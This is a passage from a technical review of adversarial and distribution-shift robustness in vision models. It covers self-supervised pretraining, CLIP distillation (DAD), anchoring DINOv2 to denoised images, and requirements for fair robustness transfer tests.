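On ImageNet, four of the seven self-supervised models beat the supervised one under attack, and three do slightly worse. All seven beat it on the other classification datasets. Their lead is smaller in segmentation, and three of them fall behind in detection. The detection attack, T-SEA, places an optimised patch on the image, so any advantage these models have against small perturbations doesn't reliably extend to patches.

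Fine-tuning also changes the ranking. With frozen features, a model's percentage loss under attack on ImageNet has a correlation of 0.94 with its loss on the other classification datasets. After fine-tuning, the correlation is only 0.36 for attacks fitted to each image, but it stays at 0.93 for perturbations shared by all images. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave models' weaknesses to shared perturbations in place.

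On average, the fine-tuned models lost less accuracy under attack than those with frozen features. This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Shafahi and colleagues, because their source network was already robust and fine-tuning could reduce that robustness.

The scores under attack do not amount to robustness in the usual sense. When Shafahi and colleagues transferred an ordinary ImageNet network to CIFAR-10, PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.01%. The ranking of the networks also depends on the attack. With frozen features, the supervised network was the most robust of the eight on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under one single-step attack. Self-supervised pretraining may provide a better starting point, but it does not replace adversarial training.

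### Noise, blur and new image sources

Images also change without an attacker. A photograph may contain fog or sensor noise, or a drawing may replace a photograph. Researchers can measure accuracy on such images both with and without an attack.

Adversarially trained networks lose some accuracy and some robustness on shifted images. For the strongest CIFAR-10 model in *OODRobustBench*, accuracy falls from 93.2% to 76.0%, and robust accuracy falls from 70.7% to 44.4%. Between the same weak and strong models as before, each additional point of robust accuracy on ordinary images comes with about 0.7 points on shifted ones. The gain is much smaller for some shifts, such as fog on ImageNet images, where it is only about 0.1 points.

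In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust models on images from several sources and found that some of the robustness carried over to an unseen source. The visual similarity between sources did not predict how much robustness carried over.

Distillation from a large pretrained model can considerably improve accuracy on images that differ from the training data. In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP as the teacher. Their method, discrete adversarial distillation (DAD), attacks CLIP rather than the student. An image generator then rebuilds each attacked image from a fixed set of visual codes, which turns the faint perturbation into a more natural-looking change. The student learns to match CLIP's predictions on the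 clean images and on the rebuilt images that CLIP still classifies correctly.

| ViT-B trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | Artistic renditions | Sketches | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 79.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 54.5 |
| CLIP's soft labels, clean images | 78.6% | 51.5% | 34.7% | 61.5 |
| DAD's images, no distillation | 80.2% | 51.7% | 36.9% | 53.0 |
| DAD | 79.6% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 53.2 |
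| DAT (attacks the student, no teacher) | 81.5% | 47.3% | 34.8% | 44.7 |

CLIP's soft labels and the rebuilt images each help with drawings, and combining them helps much more. But DAD has almost no effect on robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, where DAT is clearly better. CLIP's own corruption error is 60.2, higher than that of the ViT-B without distillation, so distilling from CLIP helps little there.

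Zhou and colleagues also applied ARD's loss to the same images with the same teacher. This loss trains the student to match CLIP's prediction for the clean image, and the student reached 55.6% on renditions, almost ten points below DAD. As with AdaAD, the teacher's prediction for the altered image was the better target when the teacher could classify that image correctly.

None of this made the networks robust to strong attacks. DAD raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 1.0% to 12.6%, but AutoAttack reduced every network in the comparison to 0.0%. The two leading methods for handling corruptions that Li, Wang and colleagues tested also failed under attack. One reached 83.5% accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images but only 1.0% on ordinary ones under attack.

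Copying a teacher's features more closely may also help. *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability* (2023) reports that students generalise better when they match the teacher's visual feature space more closely. The test images came from classes the students had never trained on, so the finding is about recognising new objects rather than resisting noise.

### Anchoring DINOv2 to denoised images

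Alignment can also target noise directly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ditch the Denoiser*, wanted DINOv2 to learn from noisy images when no clean versions exist. Their training has three stages:

1. Train a denoiser on the noisy images and use it to make a cleaner copy of the dataset.
2. Train DINOv2 on the denoised images.
3. Continue on the noisy images while a frozen DINOv2, trained on denoised images, sees the denoised version of each one. An added loss pulls the student's outputs towards the frozen model's.

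The loss compares the scores from DINOv2's output head rather than the features below it. Both versions of an image get the same crop and flip so that their outputs correspond. The finished model does not need a denoiser.

On ImageNet with extreme noise (a standard deviation of 255, the full range of a pixel value), a linear classifier on the features reached 51.0% after ordinary training on noisy images. Training on denoised images first raised this to 53.5%, and the anchor raised it to 55.8%. With milder noise, a standard deviation of 100, the full method gained only 1.4 points. (Another table in the paper gives slightly lower scores for the anchored model, 54.9% instead of 55.8% under extreme noise.)

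The frozen model has to come from the same training run as the student. A different model trained on the same denoised images gave no useful guidance, probably because the same output score means different things in separate runs.

The main experiments include no attacks, and good results on noise are weak evidence of robustness to them. Suppose a network's output is roughly linear near an image, with a gradient of equal size for each of $d$ pixel values. An ℓ∞ attack of size $\varepsilon$ then moves the output as far as random noise typically does with a standard deviation of

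$$\sigma = \varepsilon\sqrt d$$

An attack pushes every pixel value in the harmful direction, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an attack that changes each value by 4 steps has about the same effect as random noise with a standard deviation of 1,550, six times the extreme noise in these experiments.

### What a fair transfer test needs

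The most basic requirement is a baseline trained without alignment. It should have the same architecture, starting weights, data and training attack as the aligned network, but with the alignment weight set to zero. If the aligned network also has a teacher, the baseline should get as much extra computation as the teacher used.

Comparing methods at equal training compute can change the result a great deal. In the ImageNet experiments of Lu and colleagues, the anchored model and its frozen teacher together took 170 passes over the data, plus the denoiser's training, while the baseline took 100. On a 100-class subset with extreme noise, longer training removed most of the anchored model's lead, which fell from 18.8 points in the 200-pass comparison to 2.8 in the 1,000-pass one.

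The tests should include attacks at several strengths, with norms and kinds of change that neither network trained on. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one model's advantage under a natural shift can disappear when the shift becomes slightly stronger. Testers can also compare each result with the trend across existing models, as Li, Wang and colleagues do. A method transfers unusually well only if it scores higher than that trend predicts from its robustness to the training attack.

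Testers should also add adaptive attacks to AutoAttack, as the *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard paper does for doubtful results. Even changing the attack's loss can expose a false gain. When Shafahi and colleagues added five layers to a network that was not robust, its accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 6.61%, but the Carlini–Wagner attack returned it to zero. Adaptive attacks matter even more for defences such as *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which places a robust autoencoder in front of a frozen model. The attack must target both together.

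Shafahi and colleagues tested fine-tuning on clean images with their feature loss separately from adversarial fine-tuning. Comparing adversarial fine-tuning with and without the feature loss, in otherwise identical runs, would show whether preserving the old features still helps when the network trains on attacks against the new task.
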